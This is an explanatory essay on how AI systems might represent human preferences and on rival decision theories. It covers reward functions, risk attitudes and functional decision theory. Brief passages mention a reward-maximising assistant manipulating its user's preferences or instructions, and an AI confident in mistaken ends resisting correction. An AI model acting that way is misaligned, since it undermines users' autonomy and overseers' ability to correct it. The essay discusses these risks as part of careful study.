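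Suppose an assistant learns that Maya preferred one novel to another. She may have found it funnier or better written, or wanted something short for a train journey. The preference is the same in each case, but the assistant should recommend different books next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it records only that one thing ranks above another. The reasons behind it usually involve thick concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. People often construct a preference from such reasons when a choice comes up, so the preference may not have existed beforehand.

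A preferentist could treat humour, style and length as features of a novel, and let a utility function weigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a reasonable start but oversimplifies thick concepts. To judge whether a research paper is original, for example, you have to compare it with what the field already knew, and to judge whether an action was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps, in which a person evaluates the options by each concept separately, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on context and can leave some options unranked.

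A utility function may still fit Maya's preferences, just as a league table can rank every team correctly without recording how any of them play. The problem arises when an AI has to extend the ranking to new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept reward functions for narrow jobs like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but not for assistants that help with a person's whole life.

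Preferences also change over a lifetime. People get used to what is available to them, or take up an art form to learn to appreciate it. An AI that maximises somebody's current preferences might manipulate that person into new ones. Giving an AI assistant a different reward function for each context doesn't solve the problem, because if it adds up its rewards across contexts, it can gain by persuading its user to give it easier instructions.

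### A choice between two careers

Maya has offers to train as a nurse and as an architect. She has thought hard about both, and neither seems better to her. If they are equally good, a utility function must give them the same number, say 70. Now the architects offer her another £500 a year. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, so its utility must be above 70, and Maya should prefer it to nursing. But she may well be no closer to a decision. In that case the original offers weren't equally good, and neither was better than the other. No utility function can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

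Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and use it to argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. The last section used the same test to detect gaps in an AI's preferences, and found that an agent with gaps can avoid sure losses. The career example also raises the question of whether the gap is in the values themselves or only in Maya's knowledge.

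Perhaps one career is better for Maya and she can't tell which. The unknown difference could be much larger than £500, which would explain why the money doesn't decide her choice. The careers' values would then be comparable, but this wouldn't make Maya an expected utility maximiser. An unsure maximiser would average over the possibilities, and if the averages were equal, £500 would break the tie.

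The philosopher John Broome suggests that such cases are vague, so that "nursing is better" is neither true nor false, much as "he is bald" can be. Ruth Chang thinks the careers may be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. It is important for an assistant to distinguish ignorance from the other explanations. If Maya lacks information, the assistant should help her find it. If there is no better career to find, an assistant that keeps researching until it can name one will mislead her.

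Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that suggest some people have incomplete preferences. One way to represent such preferences is to give each option several scores and prefer one option to another only if it scores higher on all of them, as the holiday AI did with scenery and comfort. This can fit Maya's choices, but it no longer represents her preferences with a single number.

### The reward hypothesis

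An AI that learns by reinforcement needs rewards along the way, not just a utility for its whole life. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Rewards are usually Markov, meaning that they depend only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current state and action. Earlier events make no difference unless the state includes a record of them.

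In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among lotteries over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms from the last section, then a utility function over histories exists. One can easily turn this function into rewards by giving the agent, after each step, a reward equal to the resulting increase in the utility of its history. But calculating these rewards may require remembering the entire history.

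To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and an experience t that might come before either. Given the other axioms, the fifth amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can depend on t but not on A or B. An earlier experience can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but can't reverse which is better. They proved that preferences fit some Markov reward and discount of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

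Completeness is one of the five axioms, so they already rule out Maya's view of her careers. The new axiom also rules out some ordinary wishes.

### Treating two children alike

A robot gives snacks to Ann and Ben in turn, starting with Ann. Each snack is an apple or a biscuit. The parents don't mind which, as long as both children get the same. The robot knows whose turn it is but not what it gave out last, so it has four policies: apples for both, biscuits for both, apples for Ann and biscuits for Ben, or the reverse.

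Let the reward be a for giving Ann an apple and b for giving Ann a biscuit, and c and d for giving the same things to Ben. In each round, apples for both earns a + c, biscuits for both earns b + d, and the mixtures earn a + d and b + c. Whatever the four numbers are,

(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c).

Suppose both fair policies are optimal, and each earns the maximum, M. Then the left side is 2M, so the two unfair policies also earn 2M in total. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes both fair policies optimal therefore makes both unfair ones optimal too. The parents can't avoid this by letting one fair policy score higher than the other. If both fair policies still beat both unfair ones, the left side would be larger than the right, but the two sides are equal. Discounting doesn't help either, since it multiplies all of Ann's rewards by one fixed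 number and all of Ben's by another, whatever the robot does.

The wish to give Ann and Ben the same snack violates the fifth axiom, because what Ann gets first reverses the preference about what Ben should get. An apple for Ben is better than a biscuit if Ann got an apple, but worse if she got a biscuit.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks. One such task requires the agent to act differently in two states. Another requires it to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To test whether such tasks are rare, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no such reward, and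 these failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. Their checking algorithm is fast and produces a suitable reward function whenever one exists.

How much this matters depends on what we count as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that if the task is to follow one policy that fixes an action for each state, some Markov reward makes any such policy optimal. The parents could reward apples, and a perfectly trained robot would give apples to both children. But the same reward ranks an apple for Ann and a biscuit for Ben above biscuits for both. Training often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and Abate think a reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

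### Giving the reward a memory

The parents' problem is easy to solve by including what Ann got in the state. The reward can then be 1 whenever Ben gets the same and 0 otherwise, which makes both fair policies optimal.

Recording the entire past would be impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Researchers often use a reward machine instead, a small automaton that stores only what the reward depends on. In the snack example, it has to store one item. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to rewards that vary by chance, such as the price of ore whose purity is unpredictable. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) proves that people's instructions can require this kind of memory. Suppose two different subtasks leave a robot in the same state, but its user wants a different job to follow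 each. A reward based only on state and action can't distinguish the two cases, but one that also depends on the previous subtask can.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and take a reward's meaning to be the preferences over policies that it expresses. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two different reward functions can have the same meaning, and a small change to one can alter its meaning completely. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds the goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless slower days count against the runner, the best plan is to repeatedly slow down and then improve. They list about a dozen ways to specify goals, many of which can express more than Markov rewards can, though planning with Markov rewards takes little computation.

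Memory doesn't help with values that concern what might have happened. Someone may value being free to leave a town they never leave. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to where it started. A designer who knows the environment can penalise every state the agent can't return from. But those states differ between environments, and Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function captures the task in every environment.

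You might also want a housekeeper who wouldn't read your letters if they had the chance. If the chance never comes, an honest housekeeper and a nosy one produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues assume that nobody has a preference between policies that lead to identical histories, so their theorem doesn't cover this preference. The assumption is sensible if goals are only about results, but people also care about trustworthiness.

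### Several goals in one number

Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The usual approach is to give each aim a weight and add up the weighted scores. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a way to find the weights by asking people to compare behaviours. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

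Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward can express a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can express it too. Many reasonable rankings can't be expressed this way. Suppose Ann and Ben's parents care most about whichever child is worse off. They would rather each child got 4 units of happiness than one got 10 and the other got none, whichever child got the 10. With equal weights, the even split scores 8 and either uneven split scores 10. Giving one child's happiness more weight only increases the advantage of the split that favors that child.

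Several rewards kept separate, rather than added up, can express more than a single reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some list of rewards characterises it. But Bowling and colleagues point out that the resulting preferences violate at least one axiom.

For example, suppose the taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the average delay to at most 10 minutes. Plan A earns £50 a day with an average delay of 10 minutes, and plan B earns £80 with an average delay of 15 minutes, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the company follows the plan or leaves the taxi parked. Plan A then averages £25 and 5 minutes, and plan B £40 and 7.5 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B, which violates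 independence. A company with a monthly punctuality target might do this, and it's hard to see why that would be irrational. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives work in a similar way. An animal has to keep certain bodily variables within lethal limits, which is different from maximising a total.

A single number can also fail when the goals belong to different people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, much like the company board's votes in the last section. In the RLHF model with β = 1, a two-thirds majority means the preferred answer must score about 0.69 higher. The three differences would then have to add up to about 2.08, but for any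 set of scores they add up to 0. More data wouldn't help, because the cycle is in the preferences themselves.

### Choices about risk

Individuals violate independence too. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, one between bets A and B and one between bets C and D.

| Bet | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
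| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose bet A pays $1 million for certain, while bet B has a 0.89 chance of paying $1 million, a 0.10 chance of paying $5 million, and a 0.01 chance of paying nothing. Bet C has a 0.11 chance of paying $1 million, bet D has a 0.10 chance of paying $5 million, and both otherwise pay nothing. Most people choose A over B and D over C. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1, and $5 million have utility x. Choosing A over B means that 1 > 0.89 + 0.10x, so x is less than 1.1. Choosing D over C means that 0.10x > 0.11, so x is more than 1.1. No value of x fits both choices, however quickly extra money loses its appeal. The choices also violate the independence axiom. Replacing a 0.89 chance of $1 million with a 0.89 chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, and the axiom requires that this not change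 which bet a person prefers.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can account for both choices. We can calculate an ordinary expected utility by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For bet B, this is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × (x − 1). Buchak's theory replaces each chance p with a weight r(p). For a cautious person, r(p) might be p², which shrinks small chances of a big win the most. If x is 2, this person picks A over B, because A scores 1 and B scores 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, and picks D over C, because D scores 0.02 and C scores 0.0121.

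A defender of expected utility can reply that ending up with nothing is worse in bet B, because you would be disappointed at having turned down a certain million. If we count that disappointment as part of the outcome, the two choices no longer conflict. This plausibly describes some people, but as the last section showed, if we can redescribe outcomes without limit, any behaviour counts as maximising something.

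Rational or not, these attitudes affect what people want from an AI that acts for them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine Nate and Kate, who each like an exciting new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and each has an even chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. If the restaurants are worth 5 and 2 to both, and missing out is worth 0, then Nate's choice maximises expected utility at 2.5. If Kate weights the even chance by squaring it, it counts as a quarter, and the new restaurant is worth only 1.25 to her, less than the mediocre one's 2. An AI that knew only their utilities and the odds would make the same choice for both.

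### Whose attitude to risk should an AI follow?

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider two ways to decide an AI's attitude to risk. If the AI is a proxy for its user, it should copy the user's attitude, so Kate's AI would be cautious. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, its developer should set the attitude, or at least keep it within narrow limits.

Copying a user's attitude to risk respects people's differences, but users can be reckless. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected value of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. An AI that copied an enthusiastic gambler might take the second bet, and an AI that maximised expected value would be indifferent between the two. Other people could suffer from the loss, and the developer might be liable. Copying also requires an accurate measure of the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical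 choices don't predict real ones well, and that different ways of asking give inconsistent results.

Caution about risk can also be hard to capture in the reward used for training. Economists often model caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows, which fits within expected utility theory. But Skalse and Abate proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard functions of this kind across all possible histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much you have already won, which a Markov reward ignores. Recording past winnings in the state can overcome this.

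### Standards for a role

To decide between proxy and tool, Clatterbuck and colleagues look at people who act for others. Professional bodies set rules for lawyers, while personal assistants mostly agree on terms with their employers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turn this idea into a general alternative to preferentism. They propose that an AI should meet standards that are appropriate to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A good assistant would help Maya learn about nursing and architecture without pretending to know which is best for her. It would also leave her free to change her mind, and might refuse to help her hurt someone. Her preferences would still matter as information about how to help her.

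They point out that developers already do something like this. In RLHF, developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. On this reading, the raters' judgments are evidence about a standard, and a majority vote may be a poor way to combine them. If most raters don't notice insults aimed at a minority, a chatbot trained on their votes will probably produce such insults. It may be better to give more weight to the judgments of the people the insults target.

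One objection is that people disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no definitive list of standards and leave society to negotiate them, but negotiations can fail, and people with little power may have to accept bad terms. Roles can also be unjust, as when employers expected a good servant never to answer back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, so they need some way to criticise a role that doesn't come from the role itself. A preferentist could add that if agreement is what makes a standard legitimate, then the standard still depends on preferences about how AI should behave.

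The same mathematical limit also applies to this proposal. If developers teach a standard by fitting scores to people's judgements and training the AI to raise its score, they are still using a reward function. Giving Ann and Ben the same snack is a reasonable standard for a babysitter, and the proof about the four policies applies to it as it did to the parents' preference.

Some philosophers want AI to think about ends for itself. Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and try to find out. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome this but think it doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. In their view, a machine that is very good at achieving pointless ends isn't really intelligent, and an intelligent one would respond to reasons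 for and against the ends themselves. Such a machine could object to an unjust role. It could also be wrong about which ends are good, and if it were confident in its mistake, it might resist correction. Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty about ends is essential, and think a machine that reflected properly on its reasons would have the right kind of uncertainty. But they offer this as a direction for research. No one can yet write "responds properly to reasons" as a reward function.

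## Hypothetical cases and functional decision theory

To calculate an option's expected utility, you need to know how much you value each outcome and how probable it is if you take that option. Philosophers disagree about what this "if" means. The disagreement rarely matters in everyday decisions, but it matters a great deal when somebody has predicted the decision, and philosophers have invented strange cases of this kind to test rival theories of choice. One of these theories, functional decision theory (FDT), comes from MIRI, and its supporters think it would suit AI systems better than the older theories do.

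### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. You can take both or only box B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if they expected you to take only that box, and nothing if they expected you to take both. The predictor has since left.

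Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the option that would be the best news about the outcome. If you learned that you had taken only box B, you could be 99 per cent sure it was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both, you could be 99 per cent sure that box B was empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT, you should therefore take one box, and the same is true for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

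Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the option with the best effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B, so if the chance that it is full is p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. People who reason like this usually find box B empty. Their traditional defence is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person can't be blamed for finding the box empty.

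In a variant, you and a perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, you get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, you get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns you an extra $1,000 whatever your twin does, so CDT favours it, and two followers of CDT get $1,000 each. EDT favours cooperating, because your cooperation is excellent evidence that your twin will cooperate too. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

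Perfect twins and near-infallible predictors are fairly ordinary for computer programs, though they are fantasies for people. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, and that programmers who act on predictions about a system put it in situations like Newcomb's problem. A developer acts as this kind of predictor by running a test copy of a system and releasing the system only if the copy behaves well.

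A less exotic example came up in the comments on a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. An aircraft has three identical autopilots and follows the majority, so that no single fault can crash the plane. Schwarz considered a version in which three human pilots vote on whether to continue or divert. If the other two agree, your vote changes nothing. If they disagree, something has probably gone wrong with one of them, so diverting is safer. Judged by its effects, a vote to divert can only help. But if all three pilots reason this way, they will divert on every flight. Schwarz, who defends CDT, found this perplexing and remarked that it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that someone could set up fairly easily.

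### Cases against both older theories

MIRI's researchers think that CDT and EDT both fail, and they give a hypothetical case against each. In the case against EDT, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true and how you would respond to a letter, writes to ask you for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

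If you pay when the letter arrives, you can be sure that you have no termites, and if you refuse, you can be sure that you do. Paying is much better news, so a follower of EDT pays, even though the payment does nothing to the termites. Being willing to pay changes only when the letter arrives. With a 10 per cent initial chance of termites, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000.

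*Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), by the philosopher Levinstein and the MIRI researcher Soares, presents this case against CDT. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already decided where to go, and you will die only if you are in the same place. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Survival is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

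| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, both cities beat Olympus. Since you can't affect where Death goes, CDT rules out climbing Olympus. You go to one of the cities, meet Death there, and get 0, while someone who climbs Olympus also meets Death but gets 500.

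Levinstein and Soares also discuss an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which a stranger offers you a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it to choose a city gives you an even chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after paying for the coin. But if Death's location doesn't depend on your choice, at least one city must have at least an even chance of being safe, and going there is worth at least $500. Leading versions of CDT therefore advise you to keep your dollar and die. Most people find this absurd, though Schwarz reports that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

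### How FDT works

FDT resembles CDT, except that you imagine changing the result of your reasoning, wherever that reasoning takes place, and not just your own movements. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises it as choosing the output of your decision algorithm "that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". An agent that follows FDT goes through these steps:

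1. It regards its decision-making as a mathematical function, which takes in its beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action.
2. It identifies everything in the world that depends on what this function returns, including its own behaviour, the behaviour of any copies, and the forecasts of anyone who predicts it accurately.
3. For each possible output, it imagines that the function returns that output, and adjusts everything that depends on it.
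4. It calculates the expected utility of each imagined world and returns the output that leads to the best one.

If o stands for an outcome, u(o) for its utility, and Σ for the sum over all outcomes, the three theories value an option a as follows:

EDT: Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

CDT: Σ P(o | do(act = a)) × u(o)

FDT: Σ P(o | do(output = a)) × u(o)

The first formula uses the probability of an outcome given that you did a. The "do" in the others comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one item in a diagram of the world by hand, updating whatever depends on it, and leaving the rest unchanged. In CDT the item is your action, and the diagram shows causes. In FDT the item is your function's output, and the diagram also shows logical connections, such as the one between two calculators computing the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of connection subjunctive dependence.

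In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on your function's output, so FDT gives the same figures as EDT and you take one box. Under FDT, you also cooperate with your twin and climb Olympus. In the termite case, the infestation doesn't depend on your function, so you refuse to pay. FDT therefore agrees with EDT in some cases and with CDT in others.

Functional decision theory (FDT) differs from both CDT and EDT when box B is transparent too. Suppose the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B only if they expected you to take only box B after seeing that both boxes were full. You see that both are full. Taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking only box B gets you $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

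An agent that follows FDT treats the sight of the money as an input to its decision function, not as settling what is in the box, and asks what the function should return for that input. If the answer is "one box", there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor fills box B and the agent gets $1,000,000, and a 1 per cent chance that the predictor errs, in which case the agent sees an empty box B, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If the answer is "both boxes", the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B when it sees the money there, and leaves the $1,000 it can see in the other box.

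Blackmail works the same way. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost you $1,000,000 if it came out, and will keep quiet for $1,000. Releasing the secret would hurt the blackmailer too, so they only threaten people they expect to pay. Once the threat arrives, you should pay according to both CDT and EDT. An agent that follows FDT compares the two possible outputs of its decision function. If the function returns "pay", the agent always receives a threat and loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the agent receives a threat only when the blackmailer misjudges it. If the chance of that mistake is e, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving a threat, when e is below 0.1 per cent, because refusing then costs less than $1,000 on average. When e is higher, it pays.

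### Schwarz on blackmail

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and then published the main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz finds FDT's verdict on blackmail insane. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so you could be in this position even if you follow FDT. You are also certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing won't deter future blackmailers. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because you have already received a threat.

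A commenter objected in 2022 that an agent following FDT would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. That is true, as the calculation above shows. But if ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, the agent will still refuse whenever the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million, and one such case is enough for Schwarz's argument.

Schwarz also admits that calling the verdict insane isn't much of an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

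### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that followers of FDT end up with more of what they want. Schwarz says that this depends on how you measure it. Suppose 10,000 people would pay a $1,000 demand and 10,000 would refuse, and a blackmailer threatens all the payers and, by mistake, one of the refusers. The payers lose $10 million in total and the refusers lose $1 million, so the refusers as a group lose a tenth as much. But among only the people who were threatened, each payer loses $1,000 and the one refuser loses $1 million.

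Schwarz accepts that the comparison between groups is worthwhile, and describes it as asking what rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. But the answer depends on the environment. If someone punishes agents that follow FDT, the engineer should build something else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. For them, a fair problem is roughly one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in that problem. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that no neutral definition of fairness makes FDT the winner.

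In Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have a child. You are sure that it would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 10, a miserable one 1, and not existing 0, and that if FDT recommended against having children, there would be a 95 per cent chance that your father would have had none. Under FDT, having a child is then worth 1 and not having one is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so FDT recommends having the child. But you already exist, so you would have a better life without one.

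Defenders reply that the story is incoherent. Your father must have had you because his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back through the generations. But the first person in the line had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz answers that you only have to *believe* your father faced the same choice, and you might be wrong. This seems right. Real agents will often be unsure who reasons as they do, and a theory on which they should act on such connections must also cover cases where the evidence misleads them. But CDT also gives bad results when an agent has false beliefs about causes, so the example counts against FDT only if the belief is reasonable.

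Agents who follow CDT can also get the benefits if they have the right preferences. Twins who care about each other as much as themselves will cooperate, and someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would therefore design an agent for our world to follow CDT and care about others. The 2022 commenter complained that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy. The complaint has some merit for AI design, since an AI that preferred ruin to submission might act on that preference even when nobody was threatening it. Concern for others is more attractive, but as the last section showed, nobody yet knows how to express it as a utility function.

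### A bomb in plain sight

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill looked for a case in which FDT's advice is as bad as possible. In his case, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death slowly. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor, who makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that you would choose right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

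Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take the left box. If your function returns "left", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb there, so you will save $100. The only risk is that the predictor errs, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁴, so the trade is good unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. But you can already see the bomb in the left box, so you will burn to death if you take it.

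MacAskill argues that this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one with the highest utility, regardless of any predictions or probabilities.

Abram Demski, who defends MIRI-style decision theories, replied in comments on MacAskill's critique. Demski judges a choice by the probabilities you would have assigned before seeing anything. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that people who would take the left box do better. Demski compares someone who sees the bomb and complains to a gambler who calls an excellent bet foolish after losing it. Demski adds that a decision problem should include an explanation of how people come to face it, so that we can ask who does well overall, including the people who never see a bomb.

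MacAskill had tried to refute this standard with an example about sandwiches. You used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado is better by your old probabilities, yet you should obviously have hummus. Demski answers that we should use the old probabilities to assess whole policies, which specify what to do in response to each thing you might learn. Even by the old probabilities, the policy "have whichever I turn out to prefer" beats "always have avocado". This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best policy includes burning to death in one unlikely situation and you are in that situation. Unlike the gambler, who can't take back the bet, you can still take the other box.

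Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill didn't say what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so a bomb can only mean that the predictor made a mistake, and FDT also tells you to pay the $100. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, specifies that the prediction was about what you would do on seeing a bomb. It also recasts theories like FDT as theories of commitment. That makes the verdict easier to understand, because people often accept that it can be wise to bind yourself in advance to something you will later regret. But in Bomb you never made any such commitment, and MacAskill rejects FDT's requirement that you act as if you had.

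### When are two machines running the same algorithm?

FDT depends on knowing which parts of the world run your algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows −4 whenever ours shows 4, and 4 whenever ours shows −4. It computes something different from ours if the minus sign means the same there as here, but the same thing if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. The calculator is physically the same in both cases, so whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on how we interpret the symbols. If loose interpretations count, some part of the US economy might happen to match your algorithm, and under FDT your choice between two boxes should then depend partly on what would be good for the economy.

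Demski agrees that an account of computation mustn't allow this, and that a satisfactory account is hard to find. But Demski thinks we also need facts about which computation a system is performing for other purposes. For example, if suffering depends on what a brain computes, then whether an animal is suffering depends on which computation its brain is performing.

In 2026, some defenders proposed a more pragmatic approach. The agent starts with CDT's choice and departs from it only if it finds a link, between its own decisions and some other process, that it can test and benefit from. The two calculators have such a link, since switching the signs translates one's answers into the other's, but nobody has found a usable translation between a person's decisions and the US economy. The approach seems sensible for software, because a developer who runs a thousand copies of a program knows that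 they run the same algorithm without having to settle the philosophical question about calculators. It is harder to say how far a new version of a program shares the old version's algorithm, and a pragmatic agent would have to estimate this from how often the two behave alike. The agent's choice would also depend on its skill at finding such links, so two agents with the same goals could face the same boxes and choose differently.

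Many predictors don't run your algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and English people two, and a predictor goes by nationality alone. Your nationality doesn't depend on your decision function's output, so FDT tells you to take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Levinstein and Soares accept the verdict in a similar example about eye colour, with good reason, since taking both boxes doesn't make box B any less likely to be full if the predictor looks only at your passport. But FDT's supporters can't claim the support of everyone who favours one-boxing, because some of those people would take one box from this predictor too.

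MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which a mere physical cause of both your choice and the money, such as a brain lesion, gradually becomes a predictor that reasons about you. At some point FDT's advice must flip from two boxes to one, though the cases on either side of that point hardly differ. Demski replies that this happens in every theory that maximises expected utility, since a tiny change can reverse your choice between an option worth 1 and another worth 0.999. The reply works if the connection between you and the predictor comes in degrees, because then the two options are nearly equal in value where the advice flips. But if a process either counts as running your algorithm or doesn't, a trivial physical change could make the expected payoff from one-boxing jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and MacAskill's objection stands.

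### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

If your decision function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics. To evaluate two-boxing, FDT requires you to suppose that the same function returns "both" for that input, which is as impossible as 2 + 2 making 5. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that an agent needs such conditionals if it is part of the world it reasons about. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of them exists, and describe this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

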